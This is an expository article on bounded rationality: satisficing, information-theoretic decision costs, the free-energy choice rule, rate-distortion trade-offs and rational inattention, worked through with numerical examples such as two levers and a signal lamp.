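# Bounded agents: how computation, memory and energy are traded for accuracy

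## What is a bounded agent, and what does it run short of?

A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited time, memory, information or energy. Every real decision-maker is one, whether it is a family choosing a flat, a bird choosing where to feed, or a chess program with three minutes left on its clock. Such an agent often lacks the resources to find the best decision, so it settles for a somewhat worse one that takes less to reach. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economists, psychologists, biologists, physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have since contributed to the subject. Some of their theories are about how real agents decide, and others are about how they should.

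### Expected utility, and where it breaks down

The usual standard of comparison is an imaginary chooser without limits, who knows every option, foresees what may follow from each, and can calculate which is best. This chooser maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

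$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a possible outcome, $p_i$ its probability and $u(x_i)$ its utility. If utility equals euros, a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A bet with the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing has an expected utility of ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, the same as not betting. So the agent takes the first bet. The calculation takes four multiplications, two additions and a couple of comparisons.

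A good argument for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, it can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle), then it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. But the theorem covers only preferences, not the effort of working out which option is best.

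Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) points out that the classical rule requires the chooser to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all payoffs on one scale, and know either what each option will lead to or the probability of each outcome. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. In his chess example, a run of sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need about 32 million years.

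In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) compare choosing among a million options to finding the longest straw in a huge, disorderly heap. With no pattern to exploit, the only way to be sure of finding the longest is to measure every straw. Measuring a million straws takes one second at a microsecond each, but 114 years at an hour each. Even a plan of only twenty steps, with two possibilities at each step, has 1,048,576 versions.

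Choosing the best actions is even harder in an unknown environment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy when the agent knows how its surroundings respond to each action and the response depends only on the present situation (a Markov decision process). If the agent must learn how its surroundings work while acting in them, or sees only part of the situation, Ortega and colleagues report that no efficient algorithm finds the exact best policy. This is because an action's value then includes what it reveals for later as well as its immediate reward, and to weigh what it reveals the agent must plan for everything it might observe. With two actions and two possible observations per step, twenty steps generate about a trillion different histories.

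### What runs short

It is tempting to lump all this together as "limited brainpower", but the shortages are different and they respond to different remedies.

The chess player runs short of computing steps. All the facts are on the board, and the only obstacle is working out what follows from them. Much the same is true of a person's own beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that no human being can check all of their beliefs for consistency, and that some epistemologists therefore doubt that full consistency is the right standard for people. Checking a hundred yes-or-no beliefs by brute force would mean going through 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30.

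An agent can also lack information about its situation, and calculation cannot replace it, since no amount of calculation reveals a face-down card. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, distinguish three degrees of this scarcity. Under risk, the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in the bets above. Under ambiguity, it knows the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. Under what they call uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Their example of uncertainty, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, is planning a picnic, where the planner cannot list in advance everything that might happen. Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, held that the theory should not apply there.

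Memory limits how much information an agent can keep from one moment to the next. A memory of *m* bits has 2^m states, and if two different pasts leave it in the same state, the agent must behave identically after both. Finally, a brain or a processor uses energy on every step, and even an ideal machine must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases.

Using less of one of these resources often means using more of another. With enough processors to run every comparison of a round at once, a knock-out tournament among the million options cuts the elapsed time from a million steps to twenty rounds. But the agent still inspects all million options, as Ortega and colleagues point out about parallel search in general, and it must also build and power half a million comparators. A table of stored answers saves computing steps but uses more memory. For example, a multiplication table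 up to 1,000 × 1,000 replaces each multiplication with a look-up but has a million entries to store. An agent can also gather information to avoid computation, as a driver does by asking the way instead of working it out from the sun and the street names.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

The agent makes these savings by giving up what is usually called accuracy. Accuracy can mean that the agent's predictions are close to the truth or that its decisions are close to the best available, and an agent can have one without the other.

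Suppose frost strikes an orchard on 5 nights in 100. An unprotected frost costs the grower €1,000, and protecting the trees for a night costs €20. A forecaster who always predicts "no frost" is right on 95 nights. Another catches all five frosts but raises ten false alarms, so is right on only 90. Over the hundred nights, a grower who follows the more accurate forecaster loses €5,000, while one who follows the other loses only the €300 spent on protection.

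The effort of thinking can also make the better prediction the worse decision. Savage described a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so expected utility theory, taken strictly, requires them to compute it. If the prize is €1 and the computation takes effort worth €5, a blind guess is worth 10 cents on average, while computing the correct answer loses €4. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and he suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

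### Satisficing

Simon proposed that the agent stop looking for the best option. Instead, it sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, examines options one after another, and takes the first that reaches that level. If it finds nothing suitable for a while, it lowers the level and continues. Simon named this "satisficing" in 1956. He tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line and checking the opponent's replies to it. It needed to examine fewer than 100 of the 10^24 variations.

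Simon's other example was the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. An obvious objection is that this rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, when any sensible person would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The best possible strategy is then also to set an acceptance price, but each day's price should equal the amount the seller can expect from refusing and waiting for later offers.

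Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell the house by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, on average $15,000, so on day two any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Half the offers are above that price and average $17,500, and the other half leave the seller with the $15,000 expected from day three. Reaching day two is therefore worth $16,250 on average, so on day one the seller should accept any offer above that amount. This strategy earns $16,953 on average. Holding out for $15,000 on both of the first two days earns $16,875, which is less than half a per cent lower, while holding out for $19,500 earns only $15,463.

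Satisficing can come very close to the optimum or fall well short, depending on the aspiration level. Simon observed that the seller needs almost complete knowledge of how future offers will be distributed to calculate the right level. Applying a level once it is set takes a single comparison. His realistic seller starts high and adjusts the level as offers come in, without calculating a probability. Artinger and colleagues cite a study by Artinger and Gigerenzer of an online used-car market, where virtually all dealers similarly started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold.

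Ortega and colleagues give a logical argument for accepting "good enough". An agent can establish that an option is satisfactory by looking at that option alone, so it can inspect many options independently and stop at any time. To establish that an option is the best, the agent must compare it with all the others, which takes a complete search.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a second way to satisfice, which is to find the exact optimum for a simplified world. He and three colleagues had once studied how a factory should smooth its production when orders fluctuate. The true problem was very hard to compute, so they assumed that every cost rises with the square of some quantity. This gave them a rule that anyone could compute and that needed only the average forecast of sales instead of the whole distribution. The rule was optimal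 for the simplified factory and might be satisfactory for the real one. Simon thought that neither way of satisficing was better in general.

Many economists accepted that agents stop searching early, but argued that such agents are still maximising once the cost of search is counted. George Stigler built an influential theory of search on this idea in 1961. Simon agreed that the mathematics can be arranged that way, as he had done himself with the house, but he objected that the agent would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for it. His objection seems right about what goes on inside the agent, but experiments are needed to test whether the economists' version still predicts what the agent does. Artinger and colleagues partly reconcile the two views. Under risk, they treat optimisation as the standard, and satisficing typically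 falls short of it. Where the problem is intractable or the list of outcomes is incomplete, nobody can determine the optimum, and simple satisficing rules sometimes beat elaborate ones.

### Other ways to model the limits

Satisficing has several rivals and relatives, which disagree over what, if anything, a bounded agent still optimises.

The mildest departure from the classical rule is near-optimality, which accepts any policy whose utility is within a fixed margin of the best. Satisficing with a fixed aspiration level can be much the same thing. Near-optimality limits how much utility the agent can lose but does not account for the resources it saves in return.

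An agent that uses metareasoning weighs the benefit of further thought against the resources it would use, and stops when the benefit no longer justifies them, though this weighing also uses resources. Bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who looks for the best program that a given machine can run. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe a bounded-optimal agent as one that achieves at least as much expected utility as any other agent with the same computational resources. They contrast it with an agent that would eventually find the perfect answer, possibly long after the answer had stopped being useful.

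In another approach, the agent starts from a default policy, which it would follow without further deliberation, and incurs a penalty for every bit of information by which it departs from that default.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten went furthest from the classical rule, replacing general principles of optimality with a collection of simple heuristics, each suited to particular surroundings. One such heuristic is to count the points for and against, weighting them all equally. The psychologist Robin Dawes tried such a rule on married couples, subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sign of the result matched the couple's own verdict on whether they were happy in 40 cases out of 42. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, as did only two of the thirty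 happy ones. The sample was small, but other laboratories replicated the finding. On small data sets, equal weights commonly predict better than carefully fitted ones, so the method that needs less computation can also be more accurate.

### Bits, entropy and the distance between policies

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides a unit for measuring information and three quantities expressed in that unit.

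A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Physicists and statisticians often use natural logarithms and measure information in nats instead. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a person who always expects heads is rarely surprised. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

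Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but misreports it one time in ten. The call reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, the same as for a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The call therefore carries 0.53 bits of information. If the caller were wrong half the time, it would carry none.

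Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far a probability distribution *P* has moved from another distribution *Q*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The relative entropy of moving from the fair coin's probabilities to the bent coin's is 0.53 bits. This matches the previous figure because each call shifts the listener's belief from fifty-fifty to ninety-ten, and mutual information is the average relative entropy of such shifts. Direction matters, since moving from the bent coin to the fair one gives 0.74 bits. If *P* gives some chance to an outcome that *Q* rules out, the relative entropy is infinite.

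In a theory of choice, *Q* is the default policy and *P* is the policy the agent ends up with. Ortega and colleagues relate the distance between them to the effort of searching. Their agent draws options at random from its default policy until it finds one in a target set. If the target set holds a fraction *p* of the default probability, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives the information the decision requires in bits, so each additional bit doubles the expected number of draws. Their simulation has a million options, whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, assigned at random. An agent that accepts any option in the top hundredth, where utility is at least 0.98, needs about 100 draws, or 6.6 bits. It would need no more if there were a billion options with the same spread of utilities. Accepting only the top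 thousandth raises the guaranteed utility to 0.998 and the search to about 1,000 draws, or 10 bits. Accepting only the single best option takes about a million draws, or 20 bits.

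## How can the cost of deciding be written into a theory of choice?

Expected utility theory contains no term for the effort of finding the best action. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun represented this effort as a penalty for departing from a default policy. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest expected utility minus this penalty. The idea came from physics. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), they described decision-makers as thermodynamic machines, but the mathematics of choice is the same whether or not the penalty is physical heat.

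### The rule and its solution

Write *q(a)* for the probability of action *a* under the default policy, *p(a)* for its probability after deliberation, and *U(a)* for its utility. The agent maximises its decision free energy:

$$F[p] = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the relative entropy of the new policy with respect to the default, in nats. Each nat reduces the total by 1/β units of utility, where β is the inverse temperature.

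To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. If the policy is already the best, no such move can raise *F*, so a sliver must be worth the same on every action. Differentiating *F* shows that this worth is U(a) − (1/β) ln(p(a)/q(a)), apart from a constant that is the same for all actions. At the best policy, then,

$$U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = c \quad \text{for every action } a$$

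Solving for *p(a)* gives q(a)exp(β(U(a) − c)). The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines *c*:

$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_b q(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}$$

The agent multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's utility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number *c* is also the decision free energy of this policy, because *F* is the average over the agent's actions of U(a) − (1/β) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which equals *c* for every action. For positive β, *F* has a single peak, so every other policy has a lower *F*.

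Gottwald and Braun (2019) show in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* that Bayes' rule is a special case of the free-energy rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. In free-energy terms, the "actions" are the hypotheses, the utility of a hypothesis is the average logarithm of the probability of each observation under it, and β is the number of observations. A reasoner with more data moves further from the prior, just as an agent with more resources moves further from its default.

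### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, one with utility 1 and the other with utility 0. Its default policy is to pull each with equal probability, and β = 2, so each nat of relative entropy from that default subtracts half a unit of utility. The exponential factors are e² = 7.39 for the better lever and 1 for the worse, so the agent pulls the better one with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88%. Its expected utility is 0.881. The relative entropy is 0.33 nats (0.47 bits), equivalent to 0.164 units of utility, and subtracting this from the expected utility gives a decision free energy of 0.717.

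No other policy does as well. An agent that always pulled the better lever would earn 1, but it would use a whole bit of information (0.693 nats), which subtracts 0.347 and leaves 0.653. An agent that stuck to the default would use no information and earn 0.5.

The free energy is also what the whole decision is worth to the agent. The agent should accept a guaranteed 0.75 instead of a turn at the levers, even though it would earn 0.881 on average by playing. Gottwald and Braun likewise argue that at each step of a multi-step decision, the agent should rate a branch by the free energy of the choices that follow, because their expected utility leaves out the effort of making them.

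The agent's choices depend heavily on its default. If habit makes it pull the worse lever nine times in ten, then at β = 2 it pulls the better one only 45% of the time, although the payoffs have not changed. If the default gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it at any finite β, however good the action is. An agent that must use one default across many situations does best to use its own average policy. Its average cost of deciding is then the mutual information between situations and actions. Engineers who train robots by trial and error use the same penalty to limit how far each update moves the robot's policy.

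### From zero to infinity, and below zero

The formula gives the following results for the two levers at different values of β.

| β | Chance of the better lever | Information cost (bits) | Decision free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.47 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.863 |
| infinite | 100% | 1 | 1 |

As β approaches zero, the penalty on using information grows so large that the agent keeps its default policy, and the decision's value is the average utility under that policy. As β grows without limit, the penalty vanishes, the agent takes the best action, and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility theory.

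When β is negative, the formula gives the policy that minimises *F*, so worse actions become more likely. An agent would hardly choose its own actions this way, but it can use a negative β to describe an environment that may work against it. Ortega and Braun give the agent and its environment separate values of β. A perfectly rational agent that gives the environment a β of zero averages over what may happen. If it gives the environment a β of minus infinity, it prepares for the worst possible response, as a chess program does. Values slightly below zero make the agent cautious. For small β, the value of an uncertain prospect is roughly its average utility plus β/2 times its variance, so a negative β makes an unpredictable prospect worth less than a steady one with the same average.

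Ortega and colleagues apply this to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. People choose a box and win if the ball drawn from it is black. Most choose the known box, and most stay with it when white becomes the winning colour. No single estimate of the unknown box's contents can justify both choices. Savage made the same choices, although they violate his own theory. Ortega and colleagues give the contents of the unknown box a negative β, as though an opponent had some influence over them. If β is −4, the prize is worth 1 and every mixture is equally likely by default, a bet on the unknown box is worth about 0.35 whichever colour wins, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

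### Choosing by sampling

Computing the probabilities from the formula takes the utility of every action, which is exactly the work that a bounded agent cannot afford. Ortega and colleagues avoid it with a method called rejection sampling:

1. Draw an action at random from the default policy.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where *U* is its utility and *U\** is a target at least as high as the best utility available.
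3. If the action fails this test, discard it and draw again.

The probability of drawing and accepting an action a is proportional to q(a)exp(βU(a)), so accepted actions occur in exactly the proportions given by the formula. The agent only needs to know the utilities of the actions it draws.

With the two levers and *U\** = 1, the agent always accepts the better lever and accepts the worse one with probability e⁻² = 0.135. It accepts 57% of its draws, so it needs 1.76 draws on average. If it does not know the best payoff and sets *U\** to 2, it still ends up with the better lever 88% of the time but needs 13 draws on average. Setting *U\** too low is worse, because at *U\** = 0 the agent accepts whichever lever it draws first and so chooses as it would by default.

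In their simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues ran this sampler 300 times at each setting of β. As β increased, utility rose quickly and then levelled off, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to β. By their formula, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 options and obtains an average utility of 0.89. With β = 20 it inspects 39 options and obtains 0.95, and with β = 100 it inspects 199 and obtains 0.99.

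Simon's fixed aspiration level does better than the graded sampler on the same draws. An agent that accepts only the top 5.3% of options also inspects 19 on average, but it obtains 0.95 instead of 0.89. The graded sampler has the advantage only when effort is measured by relative entropy, because it uses 2.7 bits and the fixed level uses 4.2. The free-energy rule is therefore optimal for an agent that needs to economize on bits, but a threshold is better for limiting the number of options inspected.

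### Deciding how long to decide

In metareasoning, or thinking about how much to think, the agent maximises *U* − *C* instead of *U*, where *C* is the cost of deliberation. But finding the maximum of *U* − *C* also takes deliberation. If the agent includes that cost too, it has a third problem to solve, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before. They accept that agents can usefully think about their own thinking, but not that this solves the problem of bounded rationality in theory.

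Their answer is to take the cost out of the agent's reasoning. The agent tries only to maximise *U*, runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee, and commits to whatever it has found. To an outside observer, its choices look like a deliberate trade-off between utility and cost. In the formal version, the agent prepares a series of solutions, each suited to a higher cost than the last. The computation stops at one of these costs, which is fixed in advance but hidden from the agent.

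Gottwald and Braun give this picture some support by proving that, as β rises, the policies given by the free-energy rule form a path along which uncertainty always falls. An agent following this path could stop at any point and have the best policy for the information it had used so far.

But a search that runs out of time need not follow that path. Suppose an agent draws levers at random, remembers the best so far, and has time for three draws. It finds the better lever 87.5% of the time, almost the same as at β = 2. If the better lever pays 10 instead of 1, the agent still finds it 87.5% of the time, but the formula with β = 2 predicts practically 100%. To keep describing this agent as a free-energy maximiser, the observer would have to lower β from about 2 to about 0.2. Ortega and colleagues point out that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. The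 observer's description is therefore informative only if the same β and default fit the agent's choices in many different problems.

The sampler also needs a value of β before it starts. The regress ends if the agent's hardware or circumstances determine that value, but if the agent has to choose it, the agent is again deciding how long to decide.

### Is relative entropy the right cost?

Ortega and colleagues derive their cost from three conditions. When an agent narrows its options, the cost should depend only on the fraction of the default probability that remains, and it should rise as that fraction shrinks. It should also add up over stages, so that halving the options twice has the same cost as cutting them to a quarter in one step. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, and relative entropy follows from it. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior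 beliefs* (2021) likewise calls relative entropy a "fundamentally grounded" measure of the cost of acquiring information, since it extends Shannon's entropy to agents with prior beliefs.

The condition about stages is the most questionable, and Gottwald and Braun do without it. They start from an "elementary computation", which moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. They compare this to the reverse of a transfer from rich to poor, an idea from the economics of inequality. If the default probabilities are uneven, the agent compares each option's probability relative to its default. Any measure that rises with every elementary computation qualifies as a cost, and relative entropy is only one of many such measures.

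Another measure is the sum of p²/q over all options, minus 1. If an agent must choose one of 1,024 options that are equally likely by default, this measure is 1,023 when the agent decides in a single step. If the agent halves the options ten times, it is 1 for each halving and 10 in total. The difference resembles that between reading a telephone directory from the first page and repeatedly opening it in the middle of the part that remains. Relative entropy is 10 bits whether the agent decides in one step or ten.

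Gottwald and Braun prove that relative entropy is the only cost that never changes when an agent splits a decision into steps. For a large family of other cost measures, splitting can lower the cost but never raise it. They therefore suggest that relative entropy is the minimum processing cost of any procedure. They have not proved this in general, and they leave open the question of when another cost can be written as relative entropy plus something extra.

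Even if they are right, a minimum can be far below the resources an agent actually uses. Repeated halving works in a directory because the names are in order, so one glance shows which half to keep. In an unsorted heap of straws, no quick test shows which half contains the longest, so the agent has to measure them all. Counting in bits also treats doubling from 10 draws to 20 the same as doubling from 500,000 to a million. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to computing time or memory.

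Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, defended relative entropy as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that using more of any resource means processing more information. Their 2019 results support a weaker claim. When an agent follows the free-energy rule, raising β increases its cost by every measure they allow, so relative entropy rises along with the others. But the measures can rank two arbitrary policies differently. Suppose one policy assigns probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼ to three options, and another assigns ⅖, ⅖ and ⅕. The first puts more weight on its most likely option, but the second puts more on its top two together, so neither can be reached from the other by elementary computations, and which one has the higher cost depends on the measure.

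### An imaginary opponent

The same formula also describes an agent that has unlimited resources but is on its guard. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximising decision free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary opponent. The agent chooses its policy first. The opponent then subtracts an amount *C(a)* from the payoff of each action, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. Apart from constants that affect neither side's choice, the game is

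$$\max_p \min_C \left\{\sum_a p(a)\,[U(a) - C(a)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a q(a)\left(e^{\beta C(a)} - 1\right)\right\}$$

The opponent's best reply is C(a) = (1/β) ln(p(a)/q(a)). This lowers the utility of actions that the agent chooses with higher probability than its default does, and raises the utility of those it chooses with lower probability. Substituting this reply into the game removes the penalty term and leaves exactly the decision free energy.

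With the two levers at β = 2, the opponent takes 0.283 from the better lever and adds 0.717 to the worse one. Both are then worth 0.717, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. If the agent always pulled the better lever, the opponent would take 0.347 and leave it with 0.653. Choosing partly at random therefore protects the agent, because the opponent can do the most damage to an agent that commits to one action.

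Economists and psychologists knew a version of the choice rule decades earlier, but theirs did not include a cost of deliberation. As Ortega and colleagues recount, the economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that an agent produces the same probabilities if it always takes the action that looks best but misjudges each action's utility by a random error of a particular kind. An agent that pulls the better lever 88% of the time may be saving effort, guarding against an opponent or misreading the payoffs, and we cannot tell which from its choices in that one problem.

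## How much accuracy does each bit of information buy?

In the two-lever example, the same lever was always better. Most agents face changing situations and need information to tell which one they are in. Suppose that before each pull a lamp shows red or green with equal probability. The left lever gives a reward of 1 after red, the right lever gives a reward of 1 after green, and the wrong lever gives nothing. An agent that ignores the lamp is right half the time, while one that always follows it is right every time but uses a full bit of information per decision. Rate-distortion theory gives the best accuracy an agent can reach with any amount of information between zero and one bit per decision.

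The theory began as a way to study the compression of messages. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, considered a source that produces letters and a receiver that reproduces them imperfectly. Each kind of error has a cost, the distortion. For every average distortion that the receiver can tolerate, there is a minimum rate, in bits per letter. The same mathematics applies to action if situations take the place of the letters sent and actions take the place of the letters received. Abin, Gohari and Eckford (2026), in *Subjective Distortion*, for example, define the distortion of an action as the highest achievable reward minus the reward the agent obtains. The minimum rate for an average loss of at most *D* is

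$$R(D) = \min_{p(a\mid s)\,:\;\text{average loss} \,\le\, D} I(S;A)$$

where *S* is the situation and *A* the action. Among all policies that lose no more than *D* on average, this picks out the one whose actions depend least on the situation. The mutual information between situations and actions is known as policy complexity.

### The first half-bit and the second

For the lamp, *D* is the share of wrong pulls. An observer who cannot see the lamp starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its colour. Once the observer sees which lever the agent pulled, the only remaining doubt is whether the agent made a mistake. If mistakes have probability *D*, that doubt is at most *h(D)*, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *D*. The agent's actions must therefore carry at least 1 − *h(D)* bits about the lamp. An agent whose pulls are equally likely to be wrong on either lever uses exactly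 that amount, so

$$R(D) = 1 - h(D)$$

| Bits per decision | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first half-bit of information raises accuracy by 39 percentage points, and the second half-bit adds the last 11. The difference is much larger at the extremes, where the first six points take a hundredth of a bit and the last six take a third of a bit.

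An agent can use the slope of the curve to decide when to stop adding information. At an error rate of *D*, a small gain in accuracy takes ln((1 − D)/D) nats per unit of utility gained. If each nat reduces the agent's utility by 1/β units, it should add information until ln((1 − D)/D) equals β. At β = 2, this happens at 88% accuracy and 0.47 bits, the same figures as for the two levers with a fifty-fifty default.

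The curve is hard to reach in practice. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of storing two coin tosses in one bit, or half a bit per toss. No method for two tosses does better than storing the first and guessing the second, which gets 25% of tosses wrong. The theoretical limit at that rate is 11%, and getting close to it requires encoding a long series of tosses together. For a source that produces ones 30% of the time, the extra bits needed per symbol, above the theoretical minimum, shrink roughly with the square root of the length of the series, so cutting them to a tenth takes a series a hundred times longer.

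An agent at the lamp usually cannot wait for a hundred flashes before its first pull. If it looks at the lamp on every other turn, it uses half a bit per decision on average but is right only 75% of the time. Noisy eyesight that misreads one flash in nine would put it on the curve, but this saves nothing if its memory still has to store a whole bit. Abin and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their agent receive all its information about a series of situations before it starts, so their results are limits on what a real agent could do.

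Other problems have curves of a different shape. *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation* (Baryshnikov and Onaran, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a series of layers, with *b* options at each step. Each option takes a random time, exponentially distributed with an average of, say, one minute. Naming a route takes log₂ *b* bits per step. By the paper's formula, the fastest route averages 1 minute per step when there is no choice, 0.23 with two options, 0.10 with four and 0.05 with eight. When there are many options, each further bit per step roughly halves the travel time. As with the unsorted straws, finding the best route may take far more work than naming it.

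### When a signal is not worth reading

If the lamp is red 80% of the time, an agent that always pulls the left lever is right on 80% of its turns without using any information. Krishnamachari derives the general formula R(D) = h(p) − h(D), where *p* is the probability of the rarer signal and *D* is the error rate. Here *p* is 0.2, so R(D) = 0.722 − h(D), which falls to zero at an error rate of 20%.

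At that point the slope is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats per unit of utility. The first small amount of information therefore subtracts (ln 4)/β for each unit of utility it adds, and later amounts subtract more per unit. If β is below ln 4, even the first amount subtracts more than it adds, so the agent should ignore the lamp. When the colours are equally likely, the slope starts at ln 1 = 0, so the agent should give the lamp some attention whenever β is above zero.

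At β = 2, attending to the lamp is slightly better than ignoring it. The best policy pulls the right-hand lever on 47% of green flashes and 2% of red ones. It is correct 88% of the time and uses 0.19 bits per decision. After subtracting the penalty for information, it scores 0.813, compared with 0.8 for ignoring the lamp. Green appears on 20% of turns, but the agent pulls the right-hand lever on only 11% of them. No other policy scores higher at this β, even though this one misses more than half the green flashes and might look careless to an observer.

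### Computing the curve

Few problems have a formula as simple as the lamp's. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method in 1972 that works for any finite list of situations and actions. In the notation of choice, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a value of β and a starting default policy that gives every action some probability, such as equal probabilities.
2. For each situation, multiply the default probability of each action by exp(βU), where *U* is its utility in that situation, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
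3. Average the resulting policy over all situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. This average is the new default.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the default stops changing, then work out the mutual information and the average loss. These give one point on the curve.
5. Start again with another β to get another point.

Step 2 finds the best policy for a given default, and step 3 finds the best default for a given policy, so neither can make the overall result worse. With the lamp red 80% of the time and β = 2, the default probability of the right lever starts at 50%, falls to 27%, 19% and 15% in the first three rounds, and settles at 10.6%. At β = 1, it keeps falling towards zero. Once the probability is small, each round multiplies it by about 0.8e^(−β) + 0.2e^β. For positive β, this factor is below 1 exactly when β is below ln 4, which is the same threshold that the slope of the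 curve gives.

Krishnamachari found that 20 to 50 rounds were typically enough for a source with two symbols. Like the free-energy rule, the method requires the utility of every action, so it is mainly useful to someone studying or designing the agent.

### Rational inattention

Christopher Sims brought these ideas into economics as "rational inattention" in papers from 1998 and 2003. The 2003 paper gives the agent a fixed capacity for information. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) instead lets the agent use as much information as it likes, but subtracts a fixed amount from its payoff for each unit.

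The two versions differ when the stakes change. If the prize triples, an agent with β = 1 that had ignored the mostly red lamp should behave as if β were 3, so it starts to watch the lamp and is right 95% of the time. An agent with a fixed capacity of 0.19 bits is right 88% of the time whatever the prize.

In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent does not know the utility of each action in advance. It can ask any questions before acting, at a cost proportional to the average reduction in its uncertainty. They show that the agent should never distinguish between two answers that lead to the same action, because the distinction adds cost without changing what it does. Each action then follows from a single answer, and the cost depends only on the mutual information between situations and actions. The best policy follows the free-energy rule in each situation, with 1/β as the cost per nat, except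 that the agent also chooses the default *q*. It does so to maximise the average, over all situations, of (1/β) ln Σ q(b)exp(βU(s,b)), where *U(s,b)* is the utility of action *b* in situation *s*. If the agent cannot tell the options apart beforehand, the best default gives them equal probability, and the result is the logit rule that economists had long used to describe choices.

McFadden's derivation of the logit rule assumes a particular kind of error, and Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason why errors should take that form. Their own derivation replaces this assumption with one about the cost of information. But Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model in which an agent adds a random error to each option's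 utility.

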